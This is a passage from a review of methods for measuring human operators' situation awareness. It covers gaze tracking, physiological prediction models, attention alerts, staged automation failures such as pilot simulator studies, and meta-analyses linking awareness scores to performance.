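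People can also notice things without looking directly at them. In the dial experiment, students made a fifth of all detections without looking at the dial at the right moment. Some may have seen a pointer move from the corner of an eye, or looked early and predicted the crossing, as with dial C in the example. Others may have been lucky, since the same key served all six dials and there was about one crossing a second, so a press meant for one dial could count for another.

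One way to allow for peripheral vision is to measure how close a person's gaze comes to an object, not just whether it lands on it. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) uses four circles around the point of gaze, with radii from 2.5 to 15 degrees. For each circle, the software calculates how recently an object was inside it, for how long in total, and how close to the centre on average. This makes sense for a moving car, which a driver can notice without looking straight at it, but it would not help with the dispatcher's traffic data, because she cannot read "13:35" with her peripheral vision.

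In cases like hers, not looking at information is stronger evidence of being unaware of it than looking is of understanding it. If she never looked at the time of the last update and nobody told her, she does not know how old the data are. Even if she did look, she may have misread the time or failed to connect it with the closed bridge.

The dial task hardly tests that last step, because once a student sees the pointer cross the line, there is nothing more to understand. De Winter and colleagues reply that they made the task abstract on purpose, that it resembles a pilot's monitoring of instruments, and that many SAGAT questions are just as simple. These points reasonably defend comparing the two methods on simple facts, but they don't justify using visual sampling to measure comprehension or projection.

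An overlap between the two scores also raises the correlation of 0.78, because both count the same crossings in the same one-second windows. The freeze probes tested a different moment, the end of the video. de Winter and colleagues make a similar objection to SAGAT research. When another study found a correlation of 0.56 between SAGAT scores and a hazard anticipation test, they replied that the two tests measure nearly the same thing. A harder test of visual sampling would use people's eye movements in one session to predict how they handle a different kind of event in another.

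### Predicting probe scores from body signals

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles on experiments that combined a physiological measure with a direct one, such as SAGAT, SPAM or SART. Eye tracking was the most common physiological measure, and eye movements under conscious control correlated with SA scores. Results for heart measures were mixed. Studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, consistently found a relationship with SA, but there were too few for a firm conclusion.

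Body signals also respond to workload, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. In *Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025) showed 28 non-controllers with basic knowledge of air traffic control a simulated radar screen for five seconds at a time, then asked them about call signs, positions or headings. Fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) changed with task difficulty, while pupil size did not change significantly. But workload and SA scores also changed, so the change in fixations may reflect workload rather than SA.

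Some researchers build models that predict a person's SA score. *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting* (Argyle, Gourley and colleagues, 2020) does this for forecasters assessing flash flood risk. Kieran Smith and two colleagues used a simplified flight simulator, and *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies nuclear operators handling a simulated steam generator leak.

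| Study | People | Inputs | What the model predicts | Accuracy | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 18 professional forecasters | Eye movements, and which flood they were assessing | Freeze-probe scores | Adjusted R² of 0.28 | No |
| Smith | 31 people, seven of whom had flown aircraft | EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eyes, heart, breathing, skin conductance | Freeze-probe scores | Q² of 0.41 for the total score | No |
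| Chen and colleagues | 33 licensed operators and 8 others with simulator training | Ratings of 11 factors, such as training and stress | SART self-ratings | Average error of 13.8% for overall SA | Unclear |

The forecasters' result is the weakest evidence for eye tracking. The model's adjusted R² of 0.28 means that it accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in scores, after a correction for the number of predictors. One predictor was which flood the forecaster was assessing, and its effect was clearer than that of either eye measure. The researchers also tested the model on the same recordings they had used to build it.

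Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Participants watched gauges, answered radio calls, managed fuel and took over when the autopilot failed. The researchers paused the 24-minute flight 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each level of SA. They then measured how well their models predicted scores withheld from training:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average score)

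A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. Combining separate predictions from all six kinds of sensor gave 0.21 for perception, 0.29 for comprehension, 0.34 for projection and 0.41 for the total. EEG and eye tracking on their own did slightly better on the total, at 0.48. None of 50 models trained on randomly shuffled scores did as well as the one trained on the real scores, so the signals carry some information. But with a Q² of 0.41, the typical error is still 77 per cent (√0.59) of the error from predicting the average.

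Predictions from the sensors might be less accurate for a new operator. Smith and colleagues withheld a fifth of the observations at a time for testing, but each participant had observations in both the training and test sets. Because people differ in pupil size, heart rate and brain activity, a model could identify a participant from these signals and predict that person's usual score. The researchers also averaged each score over three neighbouring trials, so a withheld score could share two of its three trials with a score used in training. If the shuffling moved scores between people as well as between trials, it would have removed these advantages too, so the comparison with shuffled data could not rule them out. The team did check candidate models by leaving out one participant at a time, but the reported accuracy figures come from tests that used the same people in training.

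Before using sensors to assess a newly hired dispatcher, an assessor needs to know how accurate the model is for people whose data was not used to train it. The nuclear study does not clearly give that figure either. Chen and colleagues left one sample out of training at a time and tested the model on it, which tests the model on new people only if each person provided a single sample. The operators also worked in teams of two or three, so the model could be trained on one team member and tested on another who had just been through the same events.

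An average error of 13.8 per cent also means little without a comparison. If half the operators rated an item 5 and the other half rated it 6, predicting 5.5 for everyone would give an average error of about 9 per cent. Chen and colleagues also report an R² of 0.83 between predicted and actual ratings. If that figure pools all ten SART items, it may be high partly because most people rate some items higher than others.

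The study used the body signals in a separate model, a dynamic Bayesian network, which estimates the probability that an operator has adequate SA at each stage of the accident. The researchers identified the network's 11 factors from 212 reports of incidents at Chinese nuclear plants, and used experts' judgements to set how strongly each one affects SA. Changes in skin conductance and pupil size update the network's estimates of stress and attention. When the researchers specified that SA had failed, the main contributors in the network were poor training and high stress, but this result partly repeats the experts' own judgements.

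Chen and colleagues report that the network's estimates stayed within about two percentage points of SAGAT scores at four stages of the accident. However, those SAGAT scores ranged only from 77.8 to 79.1 per cent, so guessing 78.5 per cent every time would have been more accurate. They also describe only two pauses for SAGAT questions, which leaves two of the four scores unexplained.

### What a model inherits from its training scores

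A model trained on probe scores reproduces the definition of SA behind those scores, along with any systematic mistakes in them. For example, if the assessor never asked about the AI planner, the model may give a high score to a dispatcher who is wrong about the planner, and better sensors would not fix this. If the training scores come from SAGAT, the model may also give low scores to people who sensibly look facts up instead of memorising them.

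Random errors, such as lucky guesses, do less harm because they tend to cancel out over many answers. A model could therefore, in principle, estimate someone's awareness better than a single freeze does. But lucky guesses make the model look worse when researchers test it, since no sensor can predict them.

Choosing a score to train a model on can also mean choosing a definition of SA, without any discussion of that choice. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) classifies people giving CPR in augmented reality as having "good" or "poor" awareness of incidents around them. It labels awareness "poor" if a person answers wrongly about what they perceived or what it meant, or makes a decision that lacks common sense or does not match their behaviour. The two criteria about decisions fall outside Endsley's definition of SA, which excludes decisions and actions. The nuclear operators' SART ratings have a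 different problem, because even a perfect prediction of them would only show how aware the operators thought they were.

### Alerts for information the operator has missed

Gaze can also trigger help while the operator is working. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a display for people supervising simulated drones. The display draws attention to an important event, such as the loss of a drone, if the supervisor has not noticed it within three seconds. To avoid clutter, no cue appears if they are already looking at the right place. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) uses a similar system to compare visual cues with cues that add sound.

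Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, base their alerts on how far a reading has changed since the pilot last looked at it. They call this *awareness deviation*:

awareness deviation = 1 − e^(−|current value − last value seen| ÷ *c*)

Here *c* is a difference that would be large for the task, such as 30 knots for airspeed. If a pilot last saw 300 knots and the aircraft is now flying at 330, the deviation is 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63. It returns to zero when the pilot looks at the airspeed again. A computer voice alerts the pilot if the deviation stays above 0.6 for two seconds. For airspeed, a deviation of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 27.5 knots.

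Ten pilots made two half-hour flights in a simulator, the first without alerts. On that flight, pilots with a higher average deviation also made larger errors, with correlations of 0.88 for altitude and 0.75 for speed. Part of this relationship comes from how the two measures are defined, because a gust that pushes the aircraft away from its target speed increases both the error and the deviation until the pilot looks.

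Speed errors fell significantly with the alerts on. Altitude errors also fell and route errors rose, but neither change was statistically significant. The average time pilots took to look at a new message dropped from 7.9 to 3.2 seconds, mainly because there were fewer very long delays. Every pilot flew without alerts first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Schwerd and Schulte also counted a change as detected once the pilot looked at the relevant display. Alerts prompt pilots to look there, so a faster look does not show that the pilot understood the change sooner.

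Pilots complained about alerts that came when they were flying within the limits, and some stopped trusting the system after a few. The formula makes such false alarms likely because it assumes that a pilot knows only the last value they saw. A pilot who has just started a turn expects the heading to change and doesn't need to keep checking it. Schwerd and Schulte suggest waiting longer before giving alerts about predictable changes.

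The software also has to identify which display the pilot is looking at. In this experiment the eye tracker was off by about one degree on average, or roughly 1.4 centimetres on a screen 75 centimetres away. That was accurate enough because the researchers had placed the displays far apart, but in many real cockpits the instruments are close together. For cars, *MAAD* (2021) proposes a model that combines video of the road with an imprecise gaze signal to estimate both where the driver is looking and what they are aware of.

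Even when cues direct people's eyes, performance may not improve. Gasse, Lingler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Attention Management Systems for Dynamic Monitoring Tasks*, gave 15 people the six-dial task with two kinds of help. Either lights came on beside dials whose pointers were approaching the threshold, or a green bubble moved to one such dial at a time. Participants followed about 59 per cent of the bubble's suggestions and 54 per cent of the lights'. Yet the bubble lowered their scores by about four points from an average of roughly 52 without help, while the lights made no significant difference. The cues took no account of where people were already looking, and several participants found the bubble too fast. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the earlier correlation of 0.78 as proof that more looking leads to more detection.

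Cues can also draw attention away from the rest of the display. *Augmented visual feedback* (2020) found that people who received extra visual feedback about an aircraft thought the task was easier, but spent less time looking at other parts of the display. An assessor testing alerts should therefore also measure how well operators notice things the alerts do not cover.

Alerts change what the gaze record can show. If the dispatcher's screen flashes when the traffic data are out of date, her next look at the data is no evidence that she would have checked them without the alert. The assessor has to turn the alerts off for some sessions to find out whether she would. Even with the alerts on, the assessor can ask her what the old data mean for the van.

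## Staging automation failures and scoring the response

An assessor can also find out what operators have noticed through *performance-based measurement*. The assessor stages an event that calls for action, such as a fault in the automation, and records whether operators respond, how quickly, and whether they do the right thing. Amy Pritchett, John Hansman and Eric Johnson describe a careful version of this method in Garland and Endsley's volume. They stage situations with *testable responses*, which are actions that an operator with sufficient SA would have to take and that an observer can recognise.

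### Restaging the Strasbourg descent

Johnson and Pritchett tested whether pilots would notice the autopilot mix-up that investigators suspected in the Strasbourg crash (*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, 1995). Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator and told an experimenter, who played the co-pilot, which autopilot settings to enter. They thought the study was about landing in poor visibility with a head-up display, which shows flight data on glass in front of the pilot. The first three approaches went normally. On the fourth, each pilot asked for a descent angle of about three degrees, but the experimenter selected a vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute without saying so.

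One pilot noticed immediately and asked for the correct mode. Another took over in time, after losing about 1,500 feet. Six didn't take over until they were about 500 feet above the ground, with roughly nine seconds left at that rate of descent, and the other four hit the ground.

Yet the rapid descent worried or confused all twelve pilots. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, because they still believed the autopilot was following an angle. The pilot who had noticed immediately was the only one to work out before the run ended that the mode was wrong. Most of the others had perceived the problem without understanding its cause, so a clearer mode label might help them more than a better warning about the descent rate.

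The researchers learned some of this by questioning the pilots afterwards, and the pilots may not have reported everything that influenced them. Only one pilot mentioned the height reading that appeared on the head-up display at 500 feet, although most of those who took over did so soon after it appeared. The results may also exaggerate the danger in real cockpits. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and a real co-pilot might have caught the mistake.

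### Choosing events and defining the correct response

A staged event should leave an aware operator little choice about what to do. Pritchett and colleagues point out that standard procedures often settle the correct response when the operators are professionals. They also want events to be believable and to cover the situations that matter most. For the blood dispatcher, an assessor might stage four kinds of event, each with a harmless look-alike:

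| Kind of event | What happens | Correct response | Look-alike that needs no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation error | The planner misreads a 15:00 deadline as 16:00 and delays the order | Move the order up before the van leaves | The hospital really has postponed the order |
| Silent mode change | After a restart, the planner minimises distance instead of time | Restore the setting before the next route goes out | The planner restarts and keeps its setting |
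| Input the system was not built for | Police announce by radio that a bridge has closed | Redirect the van before its last turn-off | Police close a bridge that no van needs |
| Handover | The planner loses a van's position and returns control to the dispatcher | Find the van and route it by hand within two minutes | The signal drops briefly and the planner keeps control |

Before the session, the assessor should decide what counts as noticing, which actions are correct, and how long the operator has to respond. The clock should start when the operator could first have known about the event. If the police close a bridge at 14:05 but announce it at 14:08, a dispatcher's response time is measured from 14:08.

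Detection, response time and choice of action need separate scores. A dispatcher who hears the announcement and immediately sends the van to another closed bridge scores well on detection and response time but badly on choice of action. Pritchett and colleagues also recommend recording weak or unexpected responses, such as a question to a colleague. Such responses may show that operators distrust the information, or that they think procedure forbids them to act on it.

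Operators who never respond have no response time, and leaving them out makes the average look better than it should. The eight pilots who acted in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment lost about 2,300 feet on average, but that figure excludes the four who crashed. Reporting how many operators responded before the deadline is more informative.

An operator's earlier actions can also prevent a staged event from happening as planned. For example, if a pilot flies more slowly than expected, a staged near-collision may never happen. Johnson and Hansman therefore wrote software that adjusts the other aircraft to the pilot's position and triggers events at the right moment. In the dispatcher's simulator, the computer could announce the closure when the van is 12 minutes from its turn-off, rather than at a fixed time.

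### First failures, rare failures and false alarms

An operator who has only seen automation work has some reason to check it less. After the first failure, she knows it can fail and may guess that the assessor is planning more, so later failures test someone who has been warned. In Garland and Endsley's volume, Wickens similarly points out that test pilots in aircraft certification practise failures, but usually know from the test plan that the failures are coming.

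An assessor should report responses to the first failure separately from the rest. Each person can be surprised in this way only once, so each participant yields only one such result. In Johnson and Pritchett's study, two of twelve pilots responded in time, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that proportion runs from 2 to 48 per cent. Comparing two displays takes many more people. If 50 per cent of operators would respond in time with one display and 80 per cent with the other, researchers would need about 39 people per display to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

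Wickens argues that surprises are most dangerous for the least skilled operators. A test that uses only the best dispatchers would understate that danger. He would give such cases more weight than their frequency alone would justify, because a rare failure can do far more harm than many small delays.

Look-alike events are necessary because an operator who overrides the automation constantly will catch every failure. Suppose the planner gets one route in 200 wrong, and a dispatcher overrides 90 per cent of the bad routes and 5 per cent of the good ones. Over 2,000 routes, she corrects nine of the ten bad ones and changes about 100 good ones. Only about 8 per cent of her interventions are necessary, but she would score 90 per cent on a test made up entirely of failures.

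If the test includes events that only look like failures, the assessor can count hits and false alarms and calculate *d′*, as with true-or-false probes. The hit rate may still be higher than it would be at work, where operators may go months without seeing a failure. If half the events in a test are failures, operators soon learn to expect them.

### What staged failures have shown about automation

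In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Low SA was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept made a large difference. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* describes the loss of SA as a loss of comprehension (Level 2), which was worse under full automation than under partial automation or none. One would expect this result if people stop working out what the situation means when they let a machine decide for them.

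In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. They compared ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated strategies, selected one and carried it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed control back to the student three times, for a minute each time. The other two had three SAGAT freezes each.

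Students recovered more slowly from failures when they had been queuing boxes for the computer to process, probably because they were thinking about future boxes instead of the present one. SA scores differed only on comprehension, and students understood the task better when the computer did some or all of the selecting. At one level of automation, called automated decision making, they understood the task relatively well but recovered relatively poorly. This is possible because someone can know which boxes matter most and still be slow to notice that the computer has stopped removing them.

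The experiment could not show whether an individual student's awareness affected recovery, because the probes and the failures came in separate trials. Each student also faced six failures in 20 minutes, so most of the failures were unlikely to be a surprise. Thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by *degree of automation*. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one.

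| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers compare this pattern to felling trees, since a taller tree has farther to fall. All the correlations except the one for workload were statistically significant, though the one for SA was only barely so. The correlations show the direction of the effects but not their size, so an employer cannot use the −0.34 to work out how many seconds a dispatcher would lose.

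Performance after a failure seemed to drop most when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between this change and performance after a failure was −0.90. This finding would be useful to designers, but only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both.

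The SA result has a different weakness, which is that the meta-analysis used not only probes and questionnaires but also some mistakes as measures of SA, such as failing to notice an error that the automation had missed. The correlation therefore partly reflects performance, so it is weak evidence that lost awareness causes poor recovery. The correlation between automation and SA also differed between experiments. It was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment but +0.60 in the one with the students removing boxes, whose results also appeared in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

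Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, where people and machines interact in ways that simple tasks do not reproduce. Most of the 18 studies used students as participants. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but only three studies used experts, too few to settle the question.

Drivers' SA depends largely on what they are doing before they have to take over. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that when people did other tasks, SA was worse than in manual driving, both with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the one ahead, and with highly automated driving. Highly automated driving gives drivers more opportunity to do other tasks, while people using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road. For partial automation,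 Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies disagree about whether workload is similar to manual driving and how much more drivers look away from the road.

A takeover test should specify what drivers may do beforehand and whether the car warns them. If the car sounds an alarm, a driver who grabs the wheel within a second has shown only that she heard it. To test whether she knows what is around her, the assessor can block the lane ahead and leave only one neighbouring lane free, on the left in half the runs and on the right in the others. A driver who swerves without checking will still choose the free lane about half the time, so a single correct swerve is weak evidence that she knew which lane was free.

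### Crews who knew and did not act

The clearest evidence that a missing response can mislead an assessor comes from an early study that used testable responses, *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995). Pilots on a shared radio frequency can overhear what controllers tell other aircraft, and the researchers wanted to know what crews would lose if text messages replaced voice. They staged nine events in a flight simulator for seven crews, who could learn about each event by listening to the radio. The researchers judged from recordings, notes and control positions whether a crew was aware of each event and whether it acted.

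| Event | Unaware | Aware, took no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft ahead reports dangerous wind changes near the runway | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The aircraft ahead reports turbulence at the crew's assigned height | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Another aircraft is still on the runway where the crew will land | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The controller forgets to turn the crew towards the runway | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| An aircraft crosses the runway as the crew prepares to take off | 6 | 0 | 0 |
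| All nine events | 15 | 26 | 19 |

If the researchers had treated every failure to act as a lack of awareness, they would have counted 41 cases out of 60, including 26 in which the crew was aware of the situation. Pritchett and colleagues had used the occupied runway as an example of an event where inaction could indicate a lack of SA, but all seven crews were aware of the other aircraft.

Hansman and colleagues suggest that the crews approaching the occupied runway hesitated to conclude from an overheard conversation alone that a controller had made a mistake. Acting on a misunderstanding could also cause problems, and the simulator had no traffic display to check. By contrast, all six crews with a recorded result failed to notice the aircraft crossing in front of them before take-off, when they were busy. Better information might help these crews, whereas the approaching crews needed confirmation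 or clearer authority to act.

A correct response can be just as misleading. Several of Johnson and Pritchett's pilots relied on a rule of thumb, such as not descending faster than about 1,000 feet per minute near the ground. Pilots following such a rule could take over without knowing what the autopilot was doing. Luck and equipment also affect performance. Michael Vidulich points out in Garland and Endsley's volume that a better missile can increase a pilot's kills without improving the pilot's SA.

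### Pairing each event with a probe

To distinguish these cases, the assessor can ask about the event as well as score the response, but the question is hard to time. Asking about the bridge before the dispatcher has acted may alert her to the closure. If the assessor waits until the end of the session, the dispatcher may have already learned about it from the consequences.

One solution is to freeze the simulation when the participant first acts or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first. By then the assessor has her response, and the van has not yet reached the bridge. The assessor blanks the screens and asks her whether the planned route is usable and what the planner will do next. As in any SAGAT test, some freezes should come when nothing is wrong.

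| | She redirected the van in time | She did not |
|---|---|---|
| **She knew about the closure and the planner's next move** | Awareness probably guided her response | Look for poor controls, lack of skill, a bad decision or doubts about her authority |
| **She did not know** | Suspect luck, habit or a general rule | Lack of awareness is a likely cause, but she may also lack the skill to respond |

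A further test helps with the right-hand column. In a separate session, the assessor tells the dispatcher that a bridge has closed and that the planner will not avoid it, then asks her to redirect the van. If she still cannot do it in time, better awareness would not have been enough, and the assessor should look at the controls and her training before blaming her attention.

Pairing a probe with the response gives much better evidence than the response alone, but some doubt remains. A dispatcher can guess the answer to the probe, or know about the closure and redirect the van for some other reason.

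### Direct or indirect evidence

People who hold the state account treat a response as indirect evidence of SA, because they do not count decisions and actions as part of SA. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* takes this view and warns against inferring good SA from good performance. On this account, the crews approaching the occupied runway had at least some of the SA they needed, and the assessor should investigate why they did not act on it.

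The relational account treats acting on what the task demands as part of SA, so a staged event comes close to measuring SA directly. The crews' inaction would count against their SA, even though they could have described the problem. An assessor should still credit a crew that asked the controller about the other aircraft, because looking for more information is part of the perception-action cycle.

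Pritchett and colleagues accept that staged events allow only inferences about what operators know. They value these events because they show directly whether people working with a system know enough, and trust the information enough, to do the right thing in time. That is often the more useful question in a final decision about putting a system into service.

Under either account, an assessor can't conclude much from one event and would need to stage several different ones, but only the first will come as a real surprise. When comparing two displays, researchers can give different operators different first events and combine the results. An assessor judging one dispatcher can't do that, and has to treat her later responses as those of someone who expects trouble.

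## Checking whether awareness scores predict performance

An assessor can surprise a dispatcher with a planner failure only once but can ask her SAGAT questions in every session, so it would be useful if her SAGAT score predicted how well she would do the job. *Predictive validity* is how well scores on a measure predict task performance. *Incremental validity* is how much the scores improve a prediction based on what the employer already knows, such as the results of an ability test. Both depend on *reliability*, which is how consistent the scores are when nothing relevant has changed, because scores that are mostly luck predict little.

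### How strong is the link?

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 associations between SA and performance from 77 papers, which used ten measures of SA, and found a mean correlation of 0.26. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2020), covered 492 associations from 38 papers and had a mean of 0.24, so roughly doubling the number of papers barely changed the estimate.

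With a correlation of 0.26, about 7 per cent (0.26²) of the variation in performance is associated with variation in SA scores. If two operators were picked at random, the one with the higher SA score would perform better about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 58 per cent figure is 0.5 + arcsin(0.26) ÷ π, which assumes that both measures follow a normal curve.

Seven per cent is not negligible by the standards of personnel selection. Burgoyne and colleagues (2025) found that, among student air traffic controllers in the US military, the armed forces' standard entrance test accounted for 5.2 per cent of the variation in academic results and tests of attention control accounted for 9.1 per cent. But these are unique contributions, meaning what each test explained that the other did not, whereas the 7 per cent for SA may include variation that other measures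 would also explain.

Individual correlations also vary widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues estimated that one could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.15 and 0.60, and they could not explain most of this variation. A correlation of 0.60 would mean that SA accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in performance, while −0.15 would mean that people with better SA do slightly worse. An assessor using new probes on a new task therefore has little idea where in this range their correlation will fall.

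A newer meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and 265 effect sizes, split between performance and seven factors that may influence SA. Yuan and colleagues describe the association with performance as moderate and positive. Researchers often call a correlation of 0.3 moderate, so the disagreement with Bakdash and colleagues, who call the link weak, may be mostly about wording.

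### What happens when researchers keep only significant results

Endsley's 2021 review gives a much more favourable mean correlation of 0.46. It also found that objective measures of SA predicted performance in 89 per cent of studies. Bakdash and colleagues attribute both figures to the way she selected results. She counted a paper as fully supportive if it had a single significant result, and she averaged only the correlations that were significant or marginal (just short of significant).

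This inflates the average, especially in small studies. With 24 participants, the typical number in these papers, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on a one-tailed test, or 0.27 to be marginally significant. If the true correlation is 0.29, the average includes studies that happen to find 0.45 but leaves out those that find 0.15. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the 46 papers she had used for this question and found 241 correlations, with a mean of 0.29. Only 117 of them were significant.

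| Estimate | Data | Mean correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Significant and marginal results only | 0.46 | 21% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, critique | All 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers | 0.29 | 8% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, meta-analysis | 678 results from 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% |

The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, for a similar reason. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, a single test has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. The typical paper reported three correlations, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests reaches significance is 1 − 0.59³, or 79 per cent. With four tests it is 88 per cent. A modest correlation is therefore enough for nearly every paper to find at least one significant result. Endsley's result is still evidence of some link between SA and performance, because without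 one, only about 14 per cent of papers with three correlations would find a significant result by chance.

Endsley selected results on the grounds that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends her, and argues that Bakdash and colleagues ignored the logical connections between particular aspects of SA and performance. This is a reasonable objection to averaging everything. Knowing the age of the planner's traffic data should help the blood dispatcher keep vans away from closed bridges, but there is no reason to expect it to save fuel. A mean that includes many mismatched pairs, such as knowledge of data age and fuel use, will understate how accurately well-matched probes can predict performance.

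However, statistical significance is a bad test of relevance. An irrelevant pair can show a significant correlation by chance, and a relevant pair in a small study will often not show one. Researchers would have to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing the results, and apply the same rule across the literature. Until they do, 0.46 is not a safe estimate of the correlation for well-matched pairs, though that correlation may well be higher than 0.26.

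The lower figures may also be too high. In 14 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 further associations that researchers had tested but not reported in detail, usually because they were not significant. Counting all of these as zero gives a rough average of 0.18 across all 380 associations. That figure is pessimistic, because some of the 139 were probably not zero, since a small study can easily miss a real association.

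### Does awareness add anything to ability?

A dispatcher may score well on SAGAT just because they are quick and have a good memory, which an employer could measure with ordinary tests. Suppose an ability test correlates 0.5 with performance, SA scores correlate 0.3 with performance, and the two correlate 0.4 with each other. The SA scores alone explain 9 per cent of the variation in performance, but adding them to the ability test increases the variation explained by only 1.2 percentage points ((0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4)² ÷ (1 − 0.4²) = 0.012).

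Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*, tested whether SA improved predictions of performance in a simple air traffic simulation that the US Federal Aviation Administration used to select controllers. They first predicted three performance scores from tests of intelligence, working memory, spatial memory and personality, among other things, and then added SA. SA measured with questions during the task, using SPAM, improved the predictions. When the researchers asked the same questions offline, the answers added nothing for two of the performance scores and 2 per cent for the third.

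This is unexpected if SA is knowledge in the head, because the offline questions should have measured that knowledge more directly. Strybel and colleagues report that it was the response times that predicted how well these novices performed. That fits the situated approach, which counts finding information quickly as part of SA. Another possible explanation is that someone struggling with the traffic is busier and answers more slowly, so a slow answer may partly be a symptom of poor performance in the same session. Endsley has raised a related concern, that SPAM scores correlate with workload. Researchers could test this explanation by using response times from one session to predict performance in another.

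Incremental validity matters most in hiring, where a cheap ability test could be used instead of an awareness measure. It matters much less when the same operators try two displays, because their intelligence is the same with both.

### A curve in air combat

Some researchers think the correlations are weak because a correlation assumes a straight-line relationship. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, tested 39 F/A-18 pilots, who flew in 15 groups of four against computer-controlled enemies. After each mission, an instructor replayed it, pausing at critical moments to ask the pilots what they had perceived, understood and expected. Each pilot scored 0 or 1 on each item, so a group scored between 0 and 4 per item. A debriefing covered 73 items on average.

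The researchers made awareness harder to maintain by restricting or removing the datalink through which the aircraft share information. The groups averaged 3.54 for awareness and lost 0.40 aircraft per mission with the full datalink, compared with 1.72 and 0.97 without it. When the researchers fitted a curve to the 15 groups in each condition, awareness accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in losses with the full datalink, 67 per cent with a restricted one, and roughly half with none.

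The curve flattens as awareness improves. With the full datalink, raising a group's score from 3.2 to 3.4 cuts the predicted losses from 1.6 aircraft to 0.5, and raising it to 3.6 brings them to about zero. Some flattening is inevitable because losses cannot fall below zero. The fitted curve also turns upwards at 3.68 and predicts an implausible 0.67 losses for a group with perfect awareness.

Mansikka and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns may explain the weak results of earlier research on air combat, but their own figures make this doubtful as the main explanation. Even without fitting a curve, the correlation between the groups' perception scores and their losses ranged from −0.72 to −0.81, far stronger than 0.26. Averaging dozens of items over four pilots probably strengthened the correlation by removing much of the effect of luck. A more worrying possibility is that the instructors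 who scored awareness had watched the replay, knew who had been shot down, and assumed those pilots had missed something. The correlation with enemy aircraft destroyed was also much weaker, and significant only with the full datalink.

### How little is known about reliability

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, which Laura Moens and colleagues published in *Human Factors* in 2026, brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. The reviews contained no reliability figures for SART, for SPAM and other real-time probes, or for eye tracking and other physiological measures. Most of the reliability evidence concerned observers' ratings, and it was mixed. For SAGAT, one study of nursing students reported Cronbach's alpha values from 0.37 to 0.72. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, one of the 14 reviews, covered 25 studies of 15 instruments, and no study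 had checked every property that a good instrument should have.

The gap makes the correlation of 0.26 hard to interpret, because random error in the scores lowers it, just as it lowers the correlation between self-ratings and probe scores. If SA scores had a reliability of 0.6 and performance scores 0.7, the correlation without that error would be 0.26 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.40. This is only an illustration, because hardly anyone knows the real reliabilities. An assessor would also still have to make predictions from the actual scores, which include random error.

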